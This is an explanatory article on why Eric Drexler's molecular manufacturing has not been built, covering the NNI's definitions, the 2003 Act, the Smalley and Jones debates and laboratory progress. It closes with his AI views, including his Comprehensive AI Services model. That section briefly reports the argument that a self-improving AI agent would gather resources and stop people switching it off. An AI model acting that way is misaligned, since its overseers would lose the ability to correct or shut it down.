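# Eric Drexler on why molecular manufacturing stalled, and his later views on AI

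## What did Drexler forecast, and how does he explain the delay?

K. Eric Drexler is an American engineer who has argued since 1981 that factories of molecular machines could build products with atomic precision. In molecular manufacturing, as the idea became known, machines would make products, including large ones, by guiding reactive molecules to bond in planned places. Since 2013 Drexler has preferred the term "atomically precise manufacturing". His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* brought the idea to a wide public, and for some years "nanotechnology" meant roughly what he had described there. Nobody has built such a factory. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler put much of the blame on the US National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the federal programme that has coordinated government funding of nanotechnology since 2000. He still writes about the subject, though artificial intelligence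 now takes up more of his attention.

An early version of the idea appeared in a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who imagined people arranging atoms as they pleased. According to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003), the lecture drew little attention at the time, and Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science coined the word "nanotechnology" 15 years later. Drexler used the word in his own sense.

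### From proteins to nanofactories

Chemists already make complicated molecules, but they have little control over where a reaction happens. They mix chemicals in a liquid, and the molecules react wherever they happen to meet in the right way. Drexler gives the example of a chemist who wants to replace just one of the hundred hydrogen atoms on a lumpy molecule's surface, the one "five up and three across from the bump on the front". Stirring will seldom replace only that atom, but a machine could do it by holding the large molecule and bringing a small one up against the chosen spot.

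In a 2024 essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler explains that such a machine would hold molecules that are already reactive and restrict their motion to a precision of about 0.1 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), so that they bond reliably at the planned site. It would not pick up single atoms with tiny fingers, a picture he has been trying to dispel for decades.

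Drexler needed a way to build the first machine of this kind without already having one. In a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he proposed starting with protein. Living cells are full of molecular machines such as the ribosome, which reads a strand of RNA and links amino acids into a chain in the order that the strand specifies. The chain then folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Genetic engineers could already make DNA to order and get bacteria to produce the matching chain. If they could also design chains that fold into planned shapes, they would have machine parts. The parts could even assemble themselves, because proteins with matching bumps, hollows and sticky patches join together when heat jostles them in water. Biologists have assembled working viruses in a test tube this way. Drexler wrote that protein design would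 therefore open a path "to the fabrication of devices to complex atomic specifications".

The main difficulty was predicting how proteins fold, which Drexler compared in *Engines of Creation* to doing a jigsaw puzzle with no picture on it, whose pieces fit about equally well in many wrong ways. He argued that most biochemists worked as scientists and tried to predict how natural proteins fold, but an engineer could avoid the problem by choosing chains that fold predictably. He also quoted William Rastetter of the biotechnology company Genentech, who asked whether designing enzymes from scratch was ten or fifteen years off and answered, "Perhaps not that long."

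Protein machines stop working when they dry out, freeze or cook, so Drexler proposed using them to build tougher machines of metal, ceramic or diamond. Some of these would be assemblers, programmable devices that could position molecules and bond them in almost any stable pattern, including that of another assembler. Some readers doubted that anything so small could work reliably amid the constant jostling of heat. In response, Drexler pointed to the cell, where some DNA-copying machinery, with the help of proofreading, makes fewer than one error in 100 billion operations.

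All of this supports the claim that something can be built, but forecasting when it will be built needs other evidence. *Engines of Creation* makes that kind of forecast too. Near the end of the first chapter, Drexler answers the suggestion that people should simply wait and see by saying that these developments "will sweep the world within ten to fifty years". Counted from 1986, that is 1996 to 2036. The midpoint is 2016, but Drexler committed himself there only to the range, and he did not derive either end of it from anything. The range is so wide that the forecast has not yet failed.

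Drexler seems to have been less careful in 1995. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he and six other futurists gave dated forecasts that year, and that he expected complete assemblers by 2026, along with uploaded minds and the revival of people frozen after death. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post about the techno-optimist circle to which the seven belonged, also mentions the exercise but doesn't give the figures. The account of Drexler's forecast is second-hand, but if it is accurate, he did forecast a date and was wrong.

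By then Drexler had already set the replicating assembler aside, in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his MIT dissertation. Further study had persuaded him that tiny self-copying machines would be needlessly complex and inefficient, as Drexler (2006) recalls in the author's letter to *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the book's twentieth-anniversary edition. He replaced them with the nanofactory, a box the size of a desktop appliance or larger, in which great numbers of small specialised machines stay fixed in position. These would join simple molecules, made of common elements such as carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and silicon, into small blocks, which larger machines would join into larger blocks. A nanofactory could make the parts for another nanofactory, but no machine inside it would move away and copy itself.

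In an interview that the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy wrote up as *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler said that soft materials such as protein and DNA are difficult to design with but fairly easy to fabricate, since laboratories can already make the chains and let them assemble themselves. Hard materials such as diamond are simple to design with, but nobody can yet do the fabrication. He proposed moving from soft to hard materials in stages, starting with a kind of 3D printer made of biological molecules that works in solution. Motors would move its head in steps of about a nanometre, and the head would expose chosen sites on a surface, where building blocks drifting in the liquid could attach. Each generation of devices would help to make a stiffer and more capable one. The liquid would be eliminated last, because it moves molecules around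 without the device having to carry them.

### A calculation with no date in it

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. It uses only known science and engineering principles, avoids anything that depends on an unknown, and leaves wide margins, so that other people can check the numbers. In a 2013 article, *Big nanotech*, which Eugen Leitl reposted to a mailing list, he compares it to the mid-century calculations that showed liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the moon, though an immense amount of detailed engineering remained.

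A sum that he gave Open Philanthropy shows the method at work. Inside a nanofactory, mechanisms would carry molecular parts past a working point at about 10 centimetres a second. That is 100 million nanometres a second. If the parts sit 1 nanometre apart, 100 million of them go by each second, and so the device can perform about 100 million reactions a second:

(10 cm/s) ÷ (1 nm) = 10⁸ per second

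Real factories need long chains of such devices, and bigger machines to assemble the small blocks. To allow for this, Drexler cuts the rate by a factor of 100, to a million operations a second. He concludes that even at this rate, a nanofactory could make enough parts for another metre-scale nanofactory in about 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), given enough energy and cooling.

A rough calculation shows why the last step is plausible. In 1,000 seconds, a device working at the reduced rate performs a billion operations. If each operation added one carbon atom to a piece of diamond, the result would be a cube about 180 nanometres on a side. Drexler puts the mechanisms at tens to hundreds of nanometres, so each could make roughly its own volume of material in that time. If every machine in a factory did this, together they would make enough material for a second factory.

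The calculation's inputs are a speed, a spacing and a safety margin. It can't produce a date because it doesn't include development time, funding or the number of researchers. Drexler relied on different considerations when he discussed timing. He told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though a well-organised and properly focused effort might possibly build one in that time. The ten years ended in January 2025 without a nanofactory, so his caution was justified in this case. The condition he attached is a claim about how people organise research, and his explanation of the delay largely expands on it.

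### Drexler's account of the delay

Drexler's account of the delay begins with the popularity of the word "nanotechnology". By the late 1980s it stood for the highest of high technology, he writes, and many researchers already studying thin coatings, small particles or advanced transistors found that interest in their work multiplied when they called it nanotechnology. In a 2004 article, *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, he wrote more sharply that a vastly broadened definition let specialists "infuse unrelated research with the Feynman mystique". He does not deny that good science came of it, but he complains that the public and Congress thought they were paying for something else.

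Two of the NNI's founders unintentionally lend this some support. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Lane and Kalil (2005) recall how they argued for the programme inside the Clinton White House, where Neal Lane was science adviser and Thomas Kalil an economic adviser. They trace the concept to Feynman's lecture. One of their arguments was that the money would revitalise the physical sciences, because nanotechnology builds on fields such as condensed-matter physics, materials science and chemistry. Federal spending on nanotechnology went from $270 million in the 2000 fiscal year to more than $1 billion about five years later. Their account roughly matches Drexler's description of a coalition of existing fields gathered under an inspiring name. It doesn't show that anyone set out to deceive, since Lane and Kalil say openly what they wanted the money for.

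Popular culture then turned the replicating assemblers of *Engines of Creation* into "nanobots", bug-like machines that would run amok and convert the world into "gray goo". In April 2000, three months after the NNI's launch, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that such technologies might destroy the biosphere. Researchers who worked on particles and coatings could not produce the promised benefits or the feared dangers, and they did not want to answer for either.

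Drexler traces the alarm to a misreading of his book, and he has a point, since he wrote there that sensibly designed replicators would depend on specially prepared materials. But in the first chapter of *Engines of Creation* he also wrote that assemblers will make it possible "to remake our world or destroy it" and that a policy of waiting might end life on Earth. A funding official who found the subject frightening in 1990 could have got that impression from the book itself.

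According to Drexler, the leaders of the newly funded field then responded to both the hopes and the fears by declaring the whole idea nonsense. He writes that the founders of the NNI took care to "invite not one speaker, spend not one dime" on molecular manufacturing, and that it became a taboo subject in the United States for a decade. The best-known critic was the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, whose public exchange with Drexler appeared in 2003. In the 2004 article, Drexler stresses the irony that people who had stretched "nanotechnology" to cover almost anything small now wanted to narrow it just enough to exclude the idea that had made it famous. In a December 2003 statement, which Rawstern (2003) reprinted in *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, he said that, as a result, students who wanted to work on molecular manufacturing could not find sponsors,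 and laboratories and companies with that goal had to hide it.

The last part of the explanation is the difference between science and engineering, and it doesn't depend on hostility. Scientists look for new phenomena and publish them one at a time, while an engineering project starts from a specified machine and works back to the parts, deciding which have to exist first and which must fit together. *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space*, an anonymous review in The Space Review, takes this difference to be central to *Radical Abundance*: because the NNI had muddled the definition, nobody applied engineering methods to the goal, and so no roadmap could emerge. Drexler had made the same complaint about biochemists in 1986, before the NNI existed, and repeated it in 2015, when he told Open Philanthropy that small specialised laboratories are not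 organised in the way the work requires.

"No roadmap" cannot be literally true, because Drexler's 2013 article cites a technology roadmap for atomically precise manufacturing, drawn up with several US National Laboratories. He lacked a programme with the money and authority to follow one. Peter McCluskey (2013), a sympathetic reader of *Radical Abundance*, writes in a review of the same title that the book has too much history and too little documentation of how far the technology has advanced. He was also not convinced by Drexler's prediction that progress would speed up.

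### The NNI's definitions and the 2003 Act

Drexler's charge about the changing definition can be checked against documents. According to The Space Reviewer's account of the book, the government first funded the NNI to pursue atomically precise manufacturing, but by 2004 the strategic plan no longer mentioned that goal. The documents show a less clear-cut history than this account suggests.

Politicians talked as if they were funding molecular manufacturing. In the 2003 debates a House Democrat spoke of materials and devices "fashioned atom by atom", and a Republican senator compared nanotechnology to building a sculpture in the same way. *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* (2005), by the editors of The New Atlantis, quotes both and concludes that Congress wanted at least some of the money to go to molecular manufacturing, while virtually all of it went to more mundane research. But "atom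 by atom" is a loose phrase that also fits work nowhere near a molecular factory, such as IBM researchers spelling out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989. As Lane and Kalil remember it, the NNI emphasised the new properties that materials and devices have because they are small, and the ability to control matter at the nanometre scale.

In December 2004 the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Strategic Plan* defined nanotechnology as understanding and controlling matter at sizes between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where unusual phenomena make new applications possible. Because this definition is based on size, a coating 50 nanometres thick can meet it however its atoms are arranged. The plan's cover shows a foil made of thousands of very thin layers of nickel and aluminium, which heats up when a current triggers it and can bond components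 together. The foil is ingenious and useful, but it does not involve guiding molecules into place.

Yet NNI documents still mentioned atomic control in 2004 and later. The covering letter to the same plan opens by describing the ability to "manipulate matter at the scale of atoms and molecules". In March 2006 the NNI's website still gave a three-part definition, which the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) reproduces: work at about 1 to 100 nanometres, structures with novel properties because of their size, and "ability for atomic-scale control or manipulation". The next strategic plan, of December 2007, kept to the size range, according to PharmTech. These documents fit a gradual shift of emphasis better than a clean break in 2004. They do support the more important part of Drexler's charge, that a researcher could fully meet the 2004 definition without doing any work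 towards molecular manufacturing.

The clearest evidence that people deliberately pushed the idea aside comes from 2003. The House of Representatives' version of a nanotechnology bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing that would identify the main technical barriers and estimate a timeframe. The Senate passed the final text on 18 November and the House two days later, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December as the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The law, now in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the US Code, instead required the National Research Council to determine "the technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly". Self-assembly was already known to be feasible, since the virus proteins do it in the test tube with no machine to guide them. The science writer Philip Ball said he was unsure what such a study could achieve.

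Most accounts of the substitution come from people who had wanted the original study, but the lobbyists who opposed it did little to hide their role. An officer of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, told the journalist Howard Lovy that its leaders had objected to the section in a meeting with Senator John McCain's staff and had urged the government to concentrate on technologies with market potential within about 15 years. The group wrote approvingly in its newsletter that the bill, "contrary to earlier drafts", contained no elaborate study of "Drexler style molecular manufacturing". Its director, Mark Modzelewski, said that neither scientists nor Congress cared for "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", and later mocked the suggestion that a cabal had been involved. Rawstern collects these remarks.

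Drexler's account holds up well on this point. However, Congress removed a study rather than a research budget, and the loss was short-lived because the National Research Council committee that reviewed the NNI took up the subject anyway. It held a workshop on molecular manufacturing in February 2005 and covered the topic in its 2006 report.

### Protein design and the 2024 essay

Drexler still gives the political explanation, writing in the 2024 essay that the term "got hijacked" to fund nanomaterials and other inert products. But he now adds a technical one. Protein design, the first step of the 1981 plan, "proved to be possible, yet remarkably difficult", and he describes "40 years of disappointing progress". In his account, this obstacle disappeared only with deep learning, specifically AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts how a protein chain will fold, and diffusion models,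 which generate designs for new proteins.

Drexler's description of the whole period as disappointing came soon after *Radical Abundance* (2013), which had a markedly more positive tone. In that book he wrote that progress had gone "surprisingly fast and far, with no barriers in sight", in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*. Hanson, writing at the time, guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in 27 years, with no noticeable acceleration, and had one to three centuries to go. In 2006 Drexler had also listed protein design among the successes of the previous twenty years, as something that had gone from an idea to a task of a few weeks. These earlier remarks do not strictly contradict the later one, since a laboratory may be able to make some new proteins in weeks and still be unable to design the machine parts that Drexler wanted.

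The essay also makes the NNI less convincing as a complete explanation for the delay. The programme began nineteen years after the 1981 paper, and throughout that time the first step on Drexler's own path was held up because nobody had learned how to design proteins. He had expected engineers to get round the folding problem by choosing easy cases, but the breakthrough came from machine-learning methods that worked on both natural proteins and new designs. He writes that many successive stages remain after protein, that design is again the bottleneck, and that the pace depends on AI. He does not say how many years these stages will take.

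## Did the change in funding cause the stall?

Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology research from fiscal year 2001 to 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). When Open Philanthropy assessed molecular manufacturing in 2015, it found no focused effort to develop it, though some researchers were doing relevant work for other reasons. Drexler is therefore right that the money went elsewhere, but it is much less clear that spending it on molecular manufacturing would have produced a nanofactory.

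Richard Jones, a physicist who wrote *Soft Machines*, divides the possible explanations for the stall into three kinds in *The slow road to digital matter*, an essay from about 2025. The political explanation is that a conservative scientific establishment blocked the idea, the practical one is that its proponents underestimated how hard it would be, and the conceptual one is that they drew the wrong lessons from living cells. Jones finds the political explanation unconvincing. The evidence mostly supports him on why nobody has built a nanofactory, but politics helps explain why so few people have tried to find out how hard it would be.

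### The 2006 review

The word "nanotechnology" had several meanings before the NNI existed. In a *Whole Earth Review* critique to which Drexler wrote a rebuttal, Garfinkel (1990) reported that the director of a national laboratory at Cornell used it for small devices made with chip-making techniques. The NNI gave official backing to a broad meaning that was already in use.

The best evidence of how the government treated nanotechnology in Drexler's sense is the National Research Council's 2006 review. Congress had asked only about self-assembly, but the committee also considered more sophisticated ways of building from molecules, including Drexler's, because simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors. The chance of a fault therefore rises with the number of parts. If one joint in 10,000 goes wrong, a device with 10,000 joints will be perfect about 37 per cent of the time, but one with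 100,000 joints will be perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts.

The committee found Drexler's proposals hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. His arguments used accepted science, but they described machines that nobody could yet build, which put them outside both ordinary science and ordinary engineering. The committee compared his proposals with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets and with studies of space elevators. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such systems would eventually reach, or the best research path towards them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations that linked to the abstract models.

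In a 2010 blog post, *Molecular Manufacturing*, Drexler wrote that the committee found that the analysis rests on accepted science and addresses the major technical questions, but that only experiments can settle the matter, and that research in this direction deserves support. Adam Keiper of The New Atlantis called this a fair summary. It is fair about the science, except on speed and errors, where the committee noted that proponents had offered arguments but did not say whether they were good enough.

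Drexler's post makes the review sound more encouraging than it was. He quotes the committee's statement that the tools cannot yet be built but can be modelled on a computer, and stops just before its warning that such arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan". He also writes that the Council called for research "explicitly directed toward the development of this technology", which goes further than the review's cautious sentence about the most appropriate kind of funding. He does tell readers that the review's tone is sceptical.

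There is good evidence that even this limited recommendation was neglected. In January 2010 Keiper reported that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, "not even toward the basic exploratory experiments" that the Council had wanted. Drexler knew of only one federal document that quoted the conclusions, and he says it altered the passage so that the advice seemed to be about self-assembly.

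It is weaker evidence of a taboo. Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2* relays Keiper's account of a meeting held for the review, at which Drexler argued that the goal was feasible. Clayton Teague, who ran the office that coordinates the NNI, replied, "I agree with you very much". Teague gave up nothing by agreeing, and no funding followed.

Drexler's 2010 post also contains evidence against his case. In it he describes rapid progress in building with DNA and protein, the materials he wanted to start with, and says that biology and medicine programmes paid for most of it. So the first stage did have money, and the NNI's choices cannot have delayed it much. Drexler adds that this arrangement has limits, and compares it to making aeronautical engineers work within ornithology. He may well be right about the later stages, which no medical funder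 has a reason to pay for.

### Scientists outside the United States

Jones has two further objections to the political explanation. The first is that American disputes did not bind researchers abroad. In *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, written around the same time as Keiper's report, he estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology was being done in the United States. In the later essay he asks why, if molecular manufacturing were easy, China has not done it. The second is that science is decentralised, and proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent way to make a career.

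The argument about careers works better for small experiments than for large projects. The members of one laboratory can become famous by showing that a supposedly impossible reaction works. But Drexler has always said that a nanofactory needs many groups to make parts that fit together, which a young chemist cannot do alone.

American opinion also influenced the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, which dismissed molecular manufacturing in a report on nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy checked the relevant pages and found that they cited little more than Drexler's exchange with the chemist Richard Smalley, one paper Drexler had co-written, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist.

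Even so, British funders paid for experiments. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, won public money to test whether a microscope tip could build structures atom by atom. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* asks why other supporters of the idea did not do the same, when some of the best known were still publishing long theoretical calculations.

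Jones was advising funding bodies in Britain and the United States when he commented under a 2005 post, *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, that there was no conspiracy. He wrote that very few scientists applied for grants for molecular manufacturing because very few thought the idea had "the remotest chance of working". Drexler had complained in 2003 that the "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility was impeding American progress. The two men agree that scientists stayed away because they did not believe it would work, but disagree about whether the scientists were right, which is a question of physics and chemistry.

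### Smalley's fingers

Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow carbon molecules, and campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme. He had become interested in the field after reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991. In 2001, he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible.

He gave two reasons. Several atoms near the site of a chemical reaction affect its outcome, so he thought an assembler would need a finger to control each one. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, and there would not be enough room for them all (the "fat fingers" problem). An atom would also tend to stick to the finger carrying it, so the machine often could not release it in the right place (the "sticky fingers" problem).

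*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the exchange that followed. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours during a reaction and need no separate control. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers, so the lack of fingers does not make assemblers impossible.

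Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said it would need water. Living things can make wood and bone in water, but not steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices, rather than a liquid, would bring molecules together, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could do some of the work that water and enzymes do in a cell. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions.

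In his last letter, Smalley compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that a reaction would follow but would usually be the wrong one, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

Smalley's first argument applies only to machines that need fingers, and Drexler's don't. The claim about water was too broad. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) describes a 2003 experiment in which Japanese researchers used a microscope tip to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back, in a vacuum at 78 degrees above absolute zero. The remaining objection is that the list of things a nanofactory could make is short. This would be fatal only if the list left out the factory's own parts. Nobody yet knows how long the list is, but Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that he expected the method to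 work with a limited range of materials.

Drexler says this is all he needs, since he does not propose a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object. He wrote in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist, but also that they could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", and a hurried reader would remember the second line. Smalley attacked a cruder machine than the one in *Nanosystems*, but the ambition behind it was already in *Engines of Creation*.

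Smalley ended their debate by accusing Drexler and those around him of having "scared our children". He had just read 30 essays by Texas schoolchildren, and nearly half of them assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. In a *Book Review* of *Radical Abundance*, a blogger complains that Drexler dismisses nanobots in the book with "eye rolling" and never admits that his own first book spread the idea, in a form much easier to read than *Nanosystems*. The complaint is fair, because if molecular manufacturing lost its funding to fear of nanobots, Drexler was partly responsible. *Radical Abundance* would be more convincing if he had said so.

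### Soft machines and hard ones

Jones makes a more serious case than Smalley, because he has read *Nanosystems* closely and writes in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that its proposals break no obvious physical law. But he thinks they leave many vital mechanisms as "black boxes" and would be far harder to carry out than their supporters suppose.

Jones's main argument starts from the cell, which Drexler also uses as proof that molecular machines can work. Inside a cell, molecules constantly jostle everything around them (Brownian motion). Water is so viscous at that scale that an object stops almost as soon as the push on it ends, and surfaces stick together strongly. A scaled-down gearbox would work badly there. Living things make use of these conditions, with parts that find each other through the jostling and proteins that work by bending. Jones concludes that the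 cell is evidence for soft, floppy machines but provides little evidence about rigid ones.

Drexler replied to an earlier version of this argument in *Physics World*, and Jones reproduced the letters in 2004 in *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*. Drexler wrote that he had analysed surface forces and thermal motion at length, and that ignoring either in molecular engineering would be like ignoring gravity or air in aeronautics. He expected mature molecular machines to differ from biology as much as a jet differs from a bird. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology’s spring* (2022) uses the same comparison to warn that nanotechnology may have to work on principles nobody has thought of yet. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but machines that flap their wings turned out to be far less capable than aeroplanes.

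Viscosity matters less than it first appears because the finished nanofactory would be dry inside. But heat would still make its parts vibrate, and the early machines would have to work in water. In his 2005 post, Jones turned his doubts into six problems that researchers could study. He did not say which would be fatal, but their likely consequences differ widely.

| Problem | Jones's concern | If nobody solves it |
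|---|---|---|
| Unstable surfaces | Tiny parts are nearly all surface, and surface atoms often rearrange themselves. Some small diamond clusters have a graphite-like coating. | Designers lose some shapes |
| Thermal noise | Drexler calculated that the tip of a positioning arm would wander by less than an atom's width. That does not show that a complex machine on wobbly mountings would work. | Complex machines may have to run very cold, or may not work |
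| Friction | In some cases simulations gave much more friction than *Nanosystems* had estimated, so machines would heat up. | Factories run more slowly |
| Motor | Drexler's electric motor is only an outline, and its parts need extremely exact spacing. | Engineers need a different motor |
| Sealed interior | Stray water or oxygen would damage the machinery, but raw materials have to get in. | A dry nanofactory is ruled out |
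| Route | Nobody has a concrete plan for getting from soft, wet machines to hard, dry ones. | The factory stays possible on paper |

Only the seal, and perhaps thermal noise, could make a nanofactory physically impossible. The other problems would make it slower or less versatile, or delay its development. Jones suggested that he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology if he had to referee it, but would offer $2 million for preliminary studies of these questions.

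Several of the six problems concern calculations and designs in *Nanosystems* itself, though some of Drexler's supporters say that Jones is attacking a naive early version of the idea. A commenter on *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that everyone has known since the 1990s that engineering is different at this scale, and that this does not make it impossible. Other supporters take the criticism more seriously. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that wants to build diamond-like structures directly with microscope tips, has kept a list of unsolved technical challenges since 2001. The list, which the group calls "almost certainly incomplete", includes the concerns of Jones and Moriarty.

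Open Philanthropy interviewed Drexler, Jones, Moriarty and two others for its 2015 assessment, and found no scientific consensus that molecular manufacturing is feasible even in principle. Most interviewees thought some form of it was plausible, and none suggested that the Drexler–Smalley exchange had settled the question. Jones said progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard, though he agreed that ambitious and uncertain projects struggle to get funding. He estimated that the field would grow significantly with about $150 million over ten years, less than 1 per cent of what Congress had already appropriated for nanotechnology.

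### A project nobody organised

McCluskey, who reviewed *Radical Abundance*, has a different explanation. He argues that Drexler's forecast in *Engines of Creation* assumed that at least one government could still run something like the Manhattan Project. He thinks the United States could put its best people in charge of enormous resources from about 1940 to 1969, but lost that ability when it stopped fearing an enemy that could conquer it. He used to think that a credible rumour in 2001 that al-Qaeda was working on nanotechnology would have led the United States to build it. He now doubts that the country could have organised the work even then.

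McCluskey also explains why nobody else stepped in. Investors would have to wait perhaps 10 to 20 years, and the first company to succeed might earn little, because customers would use its machines to build better ones. Universities reward discoveries, but the work needs people who will spend years developing tools. He concedes that comparing the task to the Manhattan Project probably overstates its difficulty, unless someone wants it finished in three years.

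This fits Drexler's own view better than the story about the NNI. In his exchange with Smalley he wrote that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" could not achieve molecular manufacturing, and in 2010 he put it more bluntly: "The science is ready. The institutions are not." If he was right, keeping the original definition of nanotechnology would not have been enough, since the NNI would still have split its money among many separate laboratories.

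But the 2006 committee's findings count against the claim that the science was ready. The people running a crash programme need to know roughly what to build first, and the committee could not say which research path was best. Supporters also disagreed about where to start. Drexler wanted to begin with soft biological materials, while the Nanofactory Collaboration wanted to go straight to diamond. A well-run project might have tried both and found out sooner which one failed, but there was no guarantee that it would finish.

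### What laboratories can build

Laboratories have made the most progress with soft materials. In DNA origami, introduced in 2006, strands of DNA fold themselves into a planned shape. Drexler wrote in 2010 that the technique had made atomically precise engineering possible at a scale of hundreds of nanometres and millions of atoms. Jones, in his essay from about 2025, agrees that DNA nanotechnology has produced structures and devices to digital specifications, though only in a narrow range of materials. By 2016, Drexler and Adam Marblestone of MIT were talking to Open Philanthropy about a self-assembling molecular 3D printer as a possible step towards molecular manufacturing.

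Placing atoms with a microscope tip has gone more slowly. IBM's xenon letters date from 1989, and the 2003 experiment with silicon showed that a tip could also break and form strong bonds by mechanical force. In 2016 another group made a rewritable memory that stored a kilobyte in the positions of atoms. But these structures are flat. Rintamaki, who wants to do such experiments himself, describes what followed 2003 as "a bit of an experimental dark age". Two proposals for building upwards, from 2021 and 2023, were theoretical.

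He divides the remaining work into five steps: using mechanical force to cause a chemical reaction at a chosen place, building a three-dimensional structure that way, making a motor, making an assembler, and making an object large enough to see. By his account, researchers had taken only the first step by 2024. The positioning arm described in *Nanosystems* would by itself contain about 4 million atoms.

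Protein design has advanced further. In 1981, Drexler could only hope for computational protein design. David Baker of the University of Washington won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and designers can now make new proteins that bind to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus.

A protein binds its target when the two surfaces fit closely enough to stick. This is useful in medicine, and it is also how Drexler expected the parts of his first machines to join. But a machine part must also pick up a reactive molecule, hold it in the right place while everything around it vibrates, make it bond there and nowhere else, let go, and repeat. Thousands of different parts must do this together. A laboratory that needs one protein that binds its target can test many designs and discard the failures, so its success doesn't show that anyone can design a whole set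 of parts that work as a machine.

Speed is a problem too. A human ribosome adds about two amino acids a second, according to Works in Progress. Drexler cautiously estimates that a device in a nanofactory would perform a million operations a second, 500,000 times as many. He expects to close this gap with stiff machinery that works without water, which protein cannot provide. Better protein design should therefore speed up the first stage of his plan. But no one has yet demonstrated a route from wet machines to dry ones, and Jones said in 2005 that he could not see that move happening.

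## What has Drexler argued about AI?

Drexler now looks to AI for much of the design work that molecular manufacturing still needs, but he was interested in AI long before it could help. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on thinking machines. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, chaired his doctoral committee at MIT, and around 1990 they discussed how to make AI safe. Minsky told him to write the ideas up. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk he gave in London, Drexler (2018) said he had only just got round to it, and called the delay "decades of procrastination on something important".

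Drexler moved from nanotechnology to AI while at Oxford. When Open Philanthropy interviewed him about nanotechnology in January 2015, he was an academic visitor at the Oxford Martin School. He later became a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked across the hall from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had shaped the debate about advanced AI. Between December 2016 and November 2018, Drexler circulated a series of documents on AI that became his long report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He says in the preface that he wrote it because theories about powerful agents had drifted away from the AI that people were building. This explains why he wrote the report, but not why he changed fields. On that, he remarked in the talk only that people used to be able to discuss advanced nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and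 that now it was the other way round. He has since joined RAND Europe, where he studies the geopolitics of advanced AI, according to his *About the Author* page.

### Intelligence without a single agent

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom and others pictured an agent (a system that chooses its own actions over time to pursue a goal) that would keep improving itself until nobody could control it. With almost any open-ended goal, such an agent would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

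Drexler accepts the idea of an intelligence explosion but argues that it doesn't require a self-improving agent. His model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), starts from the fact that AI research and development consists of many separate tasks: devising training methods, building tests, searching for better network designs, designing chips, and finding out what users want. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these too. Some of this automation had already begun. In the talk, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing the settings for training a network would require human judgement. He replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind researchers then published a method that chose the settings better than people did.

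Each task that developers automate makes the next system quicker to build, so progress speeds up, much as better machine tools help engineers make better machine tools. The improvement happens across many tools and methods, so no program has to rewrite itself.

This process produces a growing collection of services. A service performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program, within limits on time and resources. One of the services is making new services, so the collection becomes general by producing services for jobs that no existing one can do. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). The process also produces agents, such as driverless cars. He expects many more of them, but sees no need for an agent that has every ability and the means to improve itself.

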